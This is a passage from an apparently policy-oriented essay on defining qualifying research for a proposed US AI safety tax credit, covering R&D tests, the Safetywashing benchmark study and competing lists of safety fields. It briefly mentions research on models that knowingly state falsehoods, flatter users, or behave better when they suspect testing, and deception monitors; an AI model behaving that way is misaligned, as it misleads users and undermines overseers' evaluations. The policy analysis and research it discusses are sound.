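A safety credit that used the UK test would need to address timing. Under that test, research ends for tax purposes when someone resolves the uncertainty or the company stops trying to resolve it. If a rival published a working deception monitor in June, the company's later work on its own monitor would probably not count unless it addressed a problem that the rival had left open. AI companies publish often enough for this to matter, so the statute should specify the date on which officials assess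 public knowledge, such as the start of each project.

The other is the choice of professional. According to *Check if your project work qualifies as research and development*, an online guide from HMRC, the UK tax authority, the competent professional is usually someone directly involved in the project. This person understands the work but is often an employee of the company claiming the credit.

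### What the statistical origin costs

The OECD wrote the five criteria mainly for surveys, where a company gains little by exaggerating. If a company wrongly reports $10 million of routine work as research, the national total is slightly too high. In a claim for the safety credit, the same mistake would give the company $2.5 million.

Parts of the OECD manual are too loose for a tax statute. A project can count as uncertain merely because nobody knows how long it will take or what it will cost, which is true of most software projects. Under the manual, statisticians may also presume that most projects at a research institute are R&D, and treat the presence of researchers, working as researchers, as a sign that a project meets all five criteria. If a tax statute adopted these shortcuts, a company could get more of its spending to qualify by moving its safety staff into a separate institute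 or giving its engineers new job titles.

The manual also leaves hard cases to judgment. For example, the OECD recommends "engineering judgement" for deciding when aircraft development becomes routine. That is reasonable advice for a statistician, who can revise an estimate later, but a court needs a rule about who must prove what. The OECD acknowledges that requests to clarify the manual often reflect "conflicting agendas and vested interests" and declines to take sides, whereas a tax court must decide for one party.

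The UK guidelines have legal force, but HMRC still sees many misunderstandings of them, and some companies confuse the general meaning of R&D with its meaning in tax law.

Adding in-house basic research to section 41's definition is probably better for a US statute than replacing the definition with the manual's. Either change is worth $1.5 million to the company on line A, but the first lets officials keep using the existing regulations and court decisions. A country with no research credit of its own would give up less by starting from the manual, but it should add the UK's requirement of an advance in the field and its own rules of evidence.

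### Could AI safety become an official category?

The five criteria cannot separate safety research from capabilities work, but the manual also sorts research by its aims. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), the manual's twelfth chapter, lists 14 socio-economic objectives, including energy, health and defense. Statisticians assign each government program to its primary objective, whatever the program's technical content. If a defense ministry funds fuel cell research to supply power in remote places, the research counts as defense even though it concerns energy.

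AI safety is not on the list. A government grant for interpretability research might appear under industrial production and technology, defense, or the general advancement of knowledge. The list follows a European Union classification last revised in 2007, and the OECD describes it as open to revision, so governments could agree to add a heading. A single country could add one sooner, because it may use its own categories at home if it converts them to the standard list when reporting to the OECD.

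A new heading would help governments compare their AI safety budgets, but it would not help an official judge a company's claim. The classification is for government budgets, and the OECD recommends leaving tax relief out of those figures, so the safety credit would not appear under the heading.

The method would also work badly for companies, because it depends on the funder's objective. A company that funds its own research could describe its objective in whatever way earns the credit. If officials classified the preference training in line B by primary objective, either all $30 million would count as safety or none of it would, and $7.5 million of credit would depend on whether the company named safety or helpfulness as its main objective.

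## Defining safety work by its purpose or by its activity

Capabilities work can meet either definition of research, so the statute needs a second rule to identify safety research. A drafter can define safety research by the company's purpose, the kind of work it did, or both. The choice affects whether the $30 million of preference training in line B qualifies, and it reopens the question of whether the $6 million of basic interpretability research in line A does.

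### A purpose test

A purpose test might read:

> "AI safety research" means qualified research whose principal purpose is to reduce the risk that an artificial intelligence system will cause serious harm.

A company would try to prove its purpose with project proposals, budget requests and the minutes of the meetings that approved them. The most convincing documents are those staff wrote before anyone was thinking about the credit. Few such documents will exist after the first year, because a company that knows about the credit will word its proposals to qualify for it.

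The word "principal" matters for mixed projects. If the statute said "sole purpose", the company would get nothing for line B, because the company also wanted a more helpful model. If the statute said "a purpose", the company would get the full $7.5 million. "Principal purpose" leads to the same all-or-nothing choice as the OECD's "primary objective".

An advantage of a purpose test is that a safety method invented next year would qualify without an amendment. But the test excludes useful work that people did for other reasons. Researchers did the $6 million of basic research with no application in mind, so it would fail a purpose test even if the statute exempted it from the business-component condition.

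### How a safety method became a product method

Preference training is now an ordinary part of building a chatbot, but it began partly as research on alignment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train software agents on tasks whose goals are hard to write as a formula. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the clip in each pair that showed better behavior. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the agent was trained to score well with it. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

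The paper's introduction gives two reasons for the work. One is the concern that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from human values. The other is that a solution "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL" (deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward). An official who had to name the work's principal purpose could have cited the introduction in support of either one.

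Other researchers soon used the method to train language models to summarize text. OpenAI's alignment team then applied it to GPT-3, a general language model, and called the result InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The team hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's own, mostly for requests from OpenAI's customers. People preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

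The training also made the models safer in some respects. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, though it did no better on tests of bias. The project came from a safety team and reduced some harms, but it also gave OpenAI a much more useful product.

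By 2023, writers usually introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by describing its usefulness. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes it as a way to make language models "easier to use and more effective". A later textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), presents its history as the path to ChatGPT. Safety researchers still disagree about whether the early work did more to reduce risk or to speed up commercial AI.

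Some of this work would probably have qualified under a purpose test in 2017. Today a company could run much the same training because its customers expect it, and still truthfully describe the training in the language of the 2017 paper.

### An activity list

The second option ignores motive:

> "AI safety research" means qualified research on interpretability, on the resistance of artificial intelligence systems to misuse and deliberate attack, or on any other subject listed in this section.

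If the credit defines safety work by activity, the company's evidence is the work itself, such as code, experiment logs and internal papers. An official with some technical help can tell whether a project is interpretability research without asking why the company paid for it. All $20 million of line A would qualify, including the $6 million of basic research.

A list of qualifying activities can subsidize capabilities work, because the same activity can serve both purposes. A team might use interpretability tools to find out why a model makes mistakes in algebra, fix the cause and sell a better model, and the team's wages would qualify for the credit. A list also excludes any method its drafters did not foresee, and it goes out of date. If Congress had listed "learning from human feedback" in 2017, it would have been subsidizing ordinary product development within about five years. Under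 the ten-year limit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, that entry would have stayed in force until 2027.

Several of the group's eight fields describe purposes rather than activities. To apply the entry on alignment, for example, an official would have to decide what a project was for. Another entry, "research on effective human-AI interaction paradigms", names an activity so broad that it could cover making a chatbot more pleasant to use. Whichever fields are listed, the entries should describe work that an inspector can recognize.

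### A list with a stated purpose

The third option combines the two:

> "AI safety research" means qualified research on a listed subject, if a written plan dated before the work began identifies a serious harm that an artificial intelligence system could cause and explains how the results are intended to help measure, understand or prevent it.

The company would produce the plan and the experiment logs, and the official would compare them. Suppose the plan for the deception monitor lists fraud by AI agents as the harm. If researchers logged how often the monitor caught false statements, the logs would support the claim. If they mostly logged algebra scores, the company would have trouble defending the claim, though it would not under the activity list.

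Companies could still abuse this version by using boilerplate, since almost any interpretability project can mention deception. It would also exclude more good work than either alternative, because a project has to satisfy both halves.

| Work | Purpose test | Activity list | List with a stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of commercial models ($14 million) | Only if safety was the main aim | Yes | Yes, with a suitable plan |
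| Basic interpretability research ($6 million) | No | Yes | Only if the plan links it to a harm |
| Preference training ($30 million) | All or nothing | Yes, if listed | Yes, if listed and the plan names a harm |
| A new safety method that no one has listed | Yes | No | No |

The forum post *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* sets out the view that some dangerous behavior appears only in the most capable models, and that some safety techniques work only on them. A company could then argue that training a larger model is itself safety research. Under the third option, it could claim the cost of studying the larger model but not the cost of building it, as long as the list does not include model training. That seems right, because otherwise the cost of almost every new frontier model could qualify.

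The third option is probably the best. Like the purpose test, it requires a reason, but it also gives the official something to check that reason against. It does not determine how much of a mixed project should count once it is admitted.

### The Safetywashing study

All three options rely on what a company says or does. An official could instead look at results and ask whether the work made a model safer or merely more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to tell these apart for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

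They began with 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put each benchmark's scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. If *B* is a model's standardized score on each benchmark and *w* is the weight of that benchmark, then

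capabilities score = *w*₁*B*₁ + *w*₂*B*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*₁₂

Llama-3 70B, a large model at the time, scored 4.58, and the older, smaller Llama-2 7B scored −1.86. Differences in this single score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in benchmark results among the 26 chat models in the study.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −100 percent means the reverse order. The table gives some of their figures for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that a higher score means a safer model.

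| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists tricks that users have written to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
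| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent. The first three benchmarks therefore correlate with general capability about as closely as two exams in the same subject correlate with each other. A developer can raise its scores on them by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem.

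The result can also depend on how researchers score a test. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. On a test of general knowledge, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, so a company that wanted to show progress could choose it over another measure, the root mean square calibration error, which had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

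When the correlation is high, a better score is weak evidence of safety research, because ordinary progress would have improved the score too. The property may still be important, and some projects to improve it may still be genuine safety research.

### What later studies found

Later evidence supports the idea of a single capabilities score. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used more recent frontier models and found that one component explained 79.4 percent of the variation in scores.

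Scores on several newer safety benchmarks improve little or not at all as models become more capable. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by testing whether models knowingly state falsehoods under pressure. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated with training compute at 87.3 percent, while honesty correlated at −59.9 percent. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a model's general ability and its tendency to choose harmful actions. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

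Incapable models can also look safe because they fail at harmful tasks as well as useful ones. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) addresses this by measuring how often eight AI agents that operate phones chose safely when they managed a relevant action at all. Two of the agents had almost equal general ability, at 53.0 and 52.8 percent, but one chose safely 88.0 percent of the time and the other 31.4 percent. A difference that large probably reflects what the developers did about safety, which is encouraging for efforts to measure that work.

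The correlations are less stable than the 2024 figures might suggest. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether models could recognize harmless behavior by AI agents. The results correlated with a test of general knowledge at 85 percent on their first nine models, but at only 16 percent on 20 models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared 10 models in 10 languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model's general ability was higher, with a correlation of −47 percent. After the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages, the correlation was −3 percent.

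Even a benchmark's classification can change. Ren and colleagues examined GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a safety benchmark because its creators hoped it would help people learn to supervise AI systems that surpass them. Two years later, Wang and colleagues used it to measure capability.

### Could the law require improvement beyond capability?

A statute could turn this research into a rule by admitting work only if it improves safety by more than the change in general capability predicts. Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point of capabilities score goes with 4 extra points on a test of resistance to misuse. A training project that raises a company's model by 1 point on capabilities and 10 points on resistance would qualify, because the resistance gain is 6 points more than predicted. If resistance had risen by only 4 points, the project would not qualify.

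The rule would admit some work that deserves the credit. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater capability would predict. But the rule would probably also admit InstructGPT, which gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 and scored slightly lower on some general benchmarks. InstructGPT's great commercial advantage was that people preferred its answers, and a capabilities score built from exam-style tests captures little of that preference. The rule would therefore do less about line B than it seems to.

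It would also exclude much of the rest of the claim. Interpretability research and evaluations help people understand a model but do not in themselves change its behavior, so lines A and C, worth $45 million, would show no improvement. Ren and colleagues left transparency out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks. The transfer limiter in line D protects the model from theft and would not affect its scores either.

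Section 41 allows the credit whether or not the research succeeds, which makes sense because a company has to decide to spend the money before it knows the result. A rule based on improvement would work more like a prize, denying the credit to a well-designed experiment that failed.

Finally, companies would train their models to score well on the test. Wang and colleagues found that a program that labeled every recording of an AI agent "unsafe" would have scored 0.690 on one benchmark's main measure, ahead of five of the 21 real models. An official could choose a better measure, but with millions of dollars at stake, companies would look for its weaknesses too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) discusses the deeper difficulty that a model's safety depends partly on who uses it and how. For example, the same knowledge of chemistry helps both a tutor and a poisoner.

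The method is more useful as a check on evidence. If a company cites a benchmark to support its claim, the statute could require the company to report how strongly that benchmark correlates with capability and to compare the same model before and after the work. Ren and colleagues found that later work often ignores researchers' existing informal norms of this kind, but a tax authority can refuse a claim that does not follow them.

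### Arbel's reply about diversion

Arbel accepts that safety benchmarks often correlate with general capability, but considers it irrational for companies to divert a modest safety subsidy to capabilities work, because their incentives to invest in it are "already saturated".

If the company in the example falsely claimed $10 million of capabilities spending as safety research, it would gain $2.5 million towards work it could easily afford without the credit, while risking penalties and damage to its reputation. Few large developers would find that attractive.

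Relabeling line B would be easier and safer. The company already planned to do that preference training because customers want a helpful model that does not embarrass them. If it describes the training as safety research, it collects $7.5 million without doing any additional work. The description is partly true, so an auditor would find no fraud. A journalist would have little to expose, and US tax returns are confidential anyway.

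This problem is also larger if Arbel's premise is right and companies already spend heavily on capabilities, because they then have a great deal of work to relabel. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies spend tens or hundreds of times as much on capabilities as on safety. At a ratio of 50 to 1, a company that spends $200 million on real safety research would spend $10 billion on capabilities. Relabeling 2 percent of that capabilities work could double the company's claim and raise its credit from $50 million to $100 million.

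This can happen without anyone in the company being cynical. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat research as relevant to safety because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. A tax department that asked each team to list its safety projects would get a list that was too broad.

The earlier draft by Eyal and Arbel would have the IRS require detailed documentation and use emerging industry benchmarks to catch superficial claims. Documentation helps expose invented projects, but a relabeled project is real and may have excellent records. Benchmarks help only if officials avoid those that any larger model would score well on.

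Every research credit pays for some work that companies would have done anyway, and Congress tolerates that in section 41. The waste is more serious in a safety credit because companies may relabel capabilities research, which the credit is supposed to counterbalance, as safety work. Penalties for false claims will not prevent this, so the drafter has to rely on a narrow list of qualifying activities and a plan that officials can compare with the work.

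## Choosing the fields to list, and whether bias and social impact belong

A drafter who combines an activity list with a stated purpose has to decide which subjects to list and which harms count as serious. Researchers have already sorted AI safety research into fields to count papers, advise funders or agree on priorities. Copying one of their lists would save work, but the lists differ on three lines of the example claim: preference training (line B), security work (line D), and studies of bias and social impact (line G).

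### Georgetown's broad definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no accepted definition of AI safety research. It therefore defined the field itself, as work meant to make AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world use "with minimal adverse side effects".

ETO's list includes robustness, explainability, alignment, monitoring and control, and "undesired bias". Bias qualifies because it can keep a system from functioning as intended. If developers have not stated what they intend, ETO assumes they do not want results that a reasonable outsider would condemn. A credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates is therefore malfunctioning, much like a self-driving car that hits someone. ETO counts work that builds a specific idea of fairness into a system, but not arguments about what fairness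 means. It also leaves out most research on protecting privacy in machine learning.

To apply the definition to a large database, ETO trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort articles. CSET staff first labeled a sample by hand. ETO then wrote simple sorting rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept a rule only if at least 74 percent of the articles it picked out were about safety. The finished classifier may do better than any single rule, but ETO acknowledges some false positives, and its *Documentation* describes the results as estimates. An error rate that is tolerable in a count of papers would be expensive in a tax credit. If officials were right about only 74 percent of the spending they accepted, $13 million of a $50 million credit would pay for work unrelated to safety.

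ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2 percent of AI research. An earlier ETO analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable clusters of work.

ETO's newest figures imply that safety articles made up nearly 3 percent of AI research from 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and says these are 21 percent of all safety articles, so the total must be about 56,000. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10 percent of AI research, which puts all AI research at about 2 million articles. Some of the apparent rise may come from improvements ETO made to its database between the two counts.

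### Company papers sorted by hand

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, defined safety research more narrowly, as technical research toward AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. Its researchers read the titles and abstracts of 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in the best-fitting of 11 categories and used a language model to check their choices. They based the categories on expert advice and earlier research agendas, including one by Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving.

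None of the 11 categories covers bias, so line G would earn no credit. Line B would do well because the largest category, "enhancing human feedback", includes preference training and accounts for 39 percent of the papers. The researchers excluded measures against model theft, so if Congress copied their list, the $5 million transfer limiter in line D would not qualify and the company would lose $1.25 million of credit. A list that is strict about harms can therefore still admit the most commercial work in the claim and exclude useful security research.

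Although the researchers sorted the papers by hand, they had to correct the study because faulty code had left relevant papers out of the collection. Arthur Conmy, commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, estimated that the study's automated list still missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers from the period.

Two of the categories contained no company papers: risks from interactions between AI systems, and techniques for limiting the harm a misaligned model can do. A list limited to fields where companies already publish would leave these out, although a credit might do the most good there.

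### How the share changes with the definition

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. It classifies 1,178 of them, or 12.5 percent, as research on safety and reliability, with the help of a language model. Its definition includes policy research, ethics and bias, and studies of products already in use.

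| Study | Sorting method | Papers covered | Is bias included? | Share counted as safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2018–2023 | Trained classifier | AI research in English | Yes | About 2% |
| ETO, 2019–2024 | Trained classifier | AI research in English | Yes | Nearly 3% (calculated from ETO's figures) |
| Strauss and colleagues, 2020–2025 | Language model | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions | Yes | 12.5% |
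| *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2022–2024 | People, with a language model as a check | Safety papers from three companies | No | Not calculated |

ETO and Strauss and colleagues both use broad definitions, so most of the gap between 2 and 12.5 percent probably comes from differences in the sets of papers they started with. ETO divides by all AI research, including those 200,000 medical articles. People arguing over whether safety research is neglected can each quote the figure that suits them.

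The company papers give a better idea of how much the definition matters. Strauss and colleagues found 383 in 63 months, about 6 a month, while the narrower study found 80 in 31 months, or 2.6 a month. Strauss and colleagues also covered Meta and Microsoft, which explains part of the difference, but their wider definition probably explains much of the rest.

Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to estimate what share of papers on testing dealt substantively with AI in actual use. The estimates ran from about 15 to 35 percent, and both models left many papers unclassified. Tax officials should not expect software to settle which field a project belongs to.

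### The Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) probably has the most useful recent list for a drafter. More than 100 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society contributed to it. The writers revised it through several rounds of comments and did not count papers. The list covers technical research that makes general-purpose AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and leaves out policy research.

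The list has four main areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and helping society withstand failures and misuse. A summary for policymakers groups the same research by problem, with headings that include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child sexual abuse material, harm to users' mental health, and loss of control over AI. Neither the list nor the summary has a heading for bias. Having both groupings suits a list with a stated purpose, because a drafter could take the qualifying activities from the main areas and the serious harms from the summary.

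One entry on the Singapore list, on cyberattacks, would need changing because it includes AI tools that help defenders find and repair weaknesses in software. A company that trains a model to find software flaws is doing capabilities work, and it can sell the result. ETO excludes research that uses AI to solve safety problems that exist independently of AI, such as detecting intruders on a network. A drafter who copies the Singapore list should add ETO's exclusion.

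Such a list also goes out of date quickly, which matters because the credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would last ten years. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had seven headings under risk assessment. Fourteen months later it had five, and resilience to failures and misuse had become a main area of its own.

### The eight proposed fields beside these lists

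| Field in the proposal | ETO | *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* | Casper and Mindermann |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Partly; policy research is less likely to count | No | Risk management, but not policy research |
| AI security | Attacks on a model's behavior | Attacks on a model's behavior, but not theft | Attacks on a model's behavior |
| AI safety (robustness and fail-safes) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
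| Bias and fairness | Yes, except theory | No | No heading |
| AI alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data privacy | Mostly no | No | No heading |
| Human-AI collaboration | Yes | No | Human oversight only |

Haykel describes the group's approach as "expansive", which is fair. All three lists support safety, alignment and transparency, and partly support security. Data privacy has the least support.

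Americans for Responsible Innovation also changed its wording on bias. Its memo calls the field "Bias and Fairness" and describes it as identifying and reducing discriminatory outcomes. Haykel later called it "Fairness" and defined it as "methods for ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits".

Suppose an employer screens job applicants with a chatbot that unfairly rejects older people. Research to correct this fits the memo's definition but may not fit Haykel's, because the employer is the user and gets the same benefit as any other employer. Making the chatbot work as well in Portuguese as in English easily fits Haykel's definition, although it is also an ordinary way to win customers in Brazil. If Congress includes the field, it should start from the memo's wording.

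### Why bias and social impact might belong

Semafor reported in 2024 that some people in the field had criticized the widening of "AI safety" to include bias, while others had praised it. The simplest argument for the wider meaning is that biased systems already hurt people. Strauss and colleagues point to reports of bias in medical triage, hiring and credit scoring. A person who cannot get a loan because of a systematic error is harmed, whether or not AI ever causes anything worse.

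Companies also appear to neglect this research. Strauss and colleagues found that work on ethics and bias now comes mostly from universities. After they adjusted for shared authorship, only six company papers dealt with behavioral risks such as persuasion and flattery, and none covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Publication is imperfect evidence, since a company that finds bias in its own model has good legal reasons not to publish it. But if companies really do little of this work, they have little to relabel, and a credit would be more likely to pay for new work than in line B.

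The public also cannot count on ordinary progress in AI to solve the problem of bias. Ren and colleagues found that scores on a test of discrimination correlated only weakly with general capability, and InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of bias.

The methods also overlap. A researcher can test whether a model discriminates by changing the age on a job application and comparing the model's answers. The same kind of comparison, with and without signs of a test, can show whether a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. One team could run both experiments with the same software. If only one experiment qualified, the company would have to divide the team's wages and an inspector would have to check the division.

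Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for such overlaps in 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety, using text-analysis software and their own coding of the abstracts. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and the safety papers more with risks from abilities AI systems may gain. Because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took the ethics papers from two conferences and most of the safety papers from a list of laboratories and individual researchers, their results are better evidence that the fields share problems than of where a statute should divide them.

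### Existing incentives and dilution

Opponents can reply that companies already have reasons to reduce bias. Employers and lenders that discriminate can face lawsuits, so they will want their AI suppliers to test for bias, and companies whose chatbots insult users lose customers. If an AI system helped cause a pandemic, no lawsuit could recover the cost from a bankrupt developer, so the case for public money is stronger for research on preventing such disasters.

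This argument works well for hiring and lending but is weaker where victims cannot tell that a system treated them differently, as when a hospital's software moves a patient down a waiting list. It also applies to preference training, where the commercial incentive is at least as strong, and its supporters may not want that result.

Listing more fields, such as bias research, could dilute support for alignment only if Congress caps the credit's total cost, because all claims would then draw on the same limited pool. Without a cap, a company's claim for bias research does not reduce what another can claim for alignment.

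A rule that rewards increases in spending can cause dilution even without a cap. Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a company compares its total spending on all eight fields with the previous year's total. It could cut interpretability research by $5 million, commission $6 million of user surveys and still show an increase. Companies could realistically be tempted to do this because surveys are much easier to buy than alignment research. Congress could set a separate baseline for each field, but companies would then have a reason to reclassify projects from one field to another.

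### How governments changed their institutes' remits

The strongest objection to including bias is political. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would instead work on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle added that dangers might also come from the models themselves.

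Officials denied that this was a change of direction. In the written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle, the minister, described these as the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". Fortune (2025) reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also insisted that the focus had been on security from the start. Others saw a retreat, and The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, among the critics. Kyle did keep other government programs on bias, including one that funds technical and social solutions to discrimination.

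The American changes went further. Biometric Update reported that in March 2025 NIST sent a revised research agreement to the partners of the US AI Safety Institute. According to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the partners and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias".

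That June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the center's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In May 2026, NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of the partners' consortium.

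A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the center in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By November it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

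NIST removed "AI safety" in the same revision as "AI fairness", so a statute that left an agency to define either term would be at risk. Both governments named work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons as a priority when they changed their institutes' remits, so a credit limited to severe risks would probably last longer than a broader one.

A further problem is that officials now use "bias" for different things. To many researchers it means unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people, but the instructions to NIST's partners concerned ideology. NIST's reorganized consortium also has a group called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, which lists its subjects as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. If the statute simply said "bias", a company could not safely plan a three-year project,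 because the Treasury could pay for research on racial discrimination under one president and on removing political opinions from chatbots under the next.

Congress can avoid this by defining the work itself:

> "Bias research" means qualified research to measure or reduce unjustified differences in an artificial intelligence system's errors or decisions between groups that federal law protects from discrimination.

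Officials would still have to judge which differences are unjustified, but they could draw on existing discrimination law.

### What line G is worth

Suppose $6 million of line G paid engineers to test whether the company's model makes more mistakes about some groups when it screens job applications or summarizes medical notes, and to try training methods that reduce the differences. The other $4 million paid for surveys and interviews about how the chatbot affects people's jobs and their trust in the news.

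| Scope of the credit | Qualifying amount in line G | Credit at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks only | $0 | $0 |
| Severe risks and technical bias research | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| Severe risks, technical bias research and social science | $10 million | $2.5 million |

To reach the full $10 million, Congress would also have to lift section 41's exclusion of social science.

The main list should probably cover severe risks, with technical bias research in a separate paragraph that has its own definition. The $1.5 million is a small part of a possible $50 million credit, and bias research is easier to recognize than much of what companies call alignment. A later Congress that objected to the paragraph could repeal it without reopening the main list.

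"Social impact" should stay off the list, because almost any market research on how people use a chatbot could fit under it. Congress can name particular harms instead. Casper and Mindermann's priorities include real-world trials of how AI systems affect users' mental health, after chatbots were involved in suicides. A statute could list those trials and exempt them from the social-science exclusion, and still give no credit for the $4 million of surveys.

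## Writing detailed criteria: what the EU's green taxonomy shows

A list of fields and harms still leaves officials to decide whether a particular project is covered. Detailed criteria for each kind of work would leave them less to decide. The European Union has tried this since 2020 with its taxonomy, a classification of economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable. Large companies use the taxonomy, which gives no tax relief, to report what share of their revenue and spending is green, so that investors can compare them.

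### Four tests for a green activity

The taxonomy rests on the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2020/852* (2020). Under its third article, which Better Regulation's *Article 3 Criteria for environmentally sustainable economic activities* reproduces, an activity must:

1. contribute substantially to at least one of six environmental objectives
2. do no significant harm to any of them
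3. respect minimum safeguards, which concern human rights and workers' rights
4. meet technical screening criteria, the detailed conditions for each activity.

The six objectives are limiting climate change, adapting to it, protecting water and seas, moving to a circular economy, preventing pollution, and protecting ecosystems. The European Commission writes the technical criteria in delegated acts, laws it adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. Those two bodies have four months to examine each act and can extend this by two months.

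The criteria can be very specific. Under the European Commission's *Annex I of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* (2023), a new building's energy demand must be at least 10 percent below the national limit for nearly zero-energy buildings. In new non-residential buildings, washbasin taps may run at no more than 6 liters a minute.

Some activities qualify although they are not green in themselves. Enabling activities help other activities contribute to environmental goals, as charging points do for electric cars. Transitional activities have no practical low-carbon alternative yet but perform well for their industry. Data centers count as transitional, and an independent auditor must check their energy-saving practices at least every three years.

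### The same steps for a biology safeguard

Suppose the company in the example claim plans an $8 million project for next year, on top of the $200 million. It wants to build a biology safeguard, a program that reads conversations with a model and blocks help with making biological weapons. The credit would be $2 million. A drafter could translate the EU's steps like this:

| Step in the taxonomy | Draft rule for biology safeguards |
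|---|---|
| Substantial contribution | The project aims to make it substantially harder to use an AI system to make or spread a biological weapon |
| No significant harm | The project does not materially raise an AI system's ability to help cause any serious harm on the statute's list |
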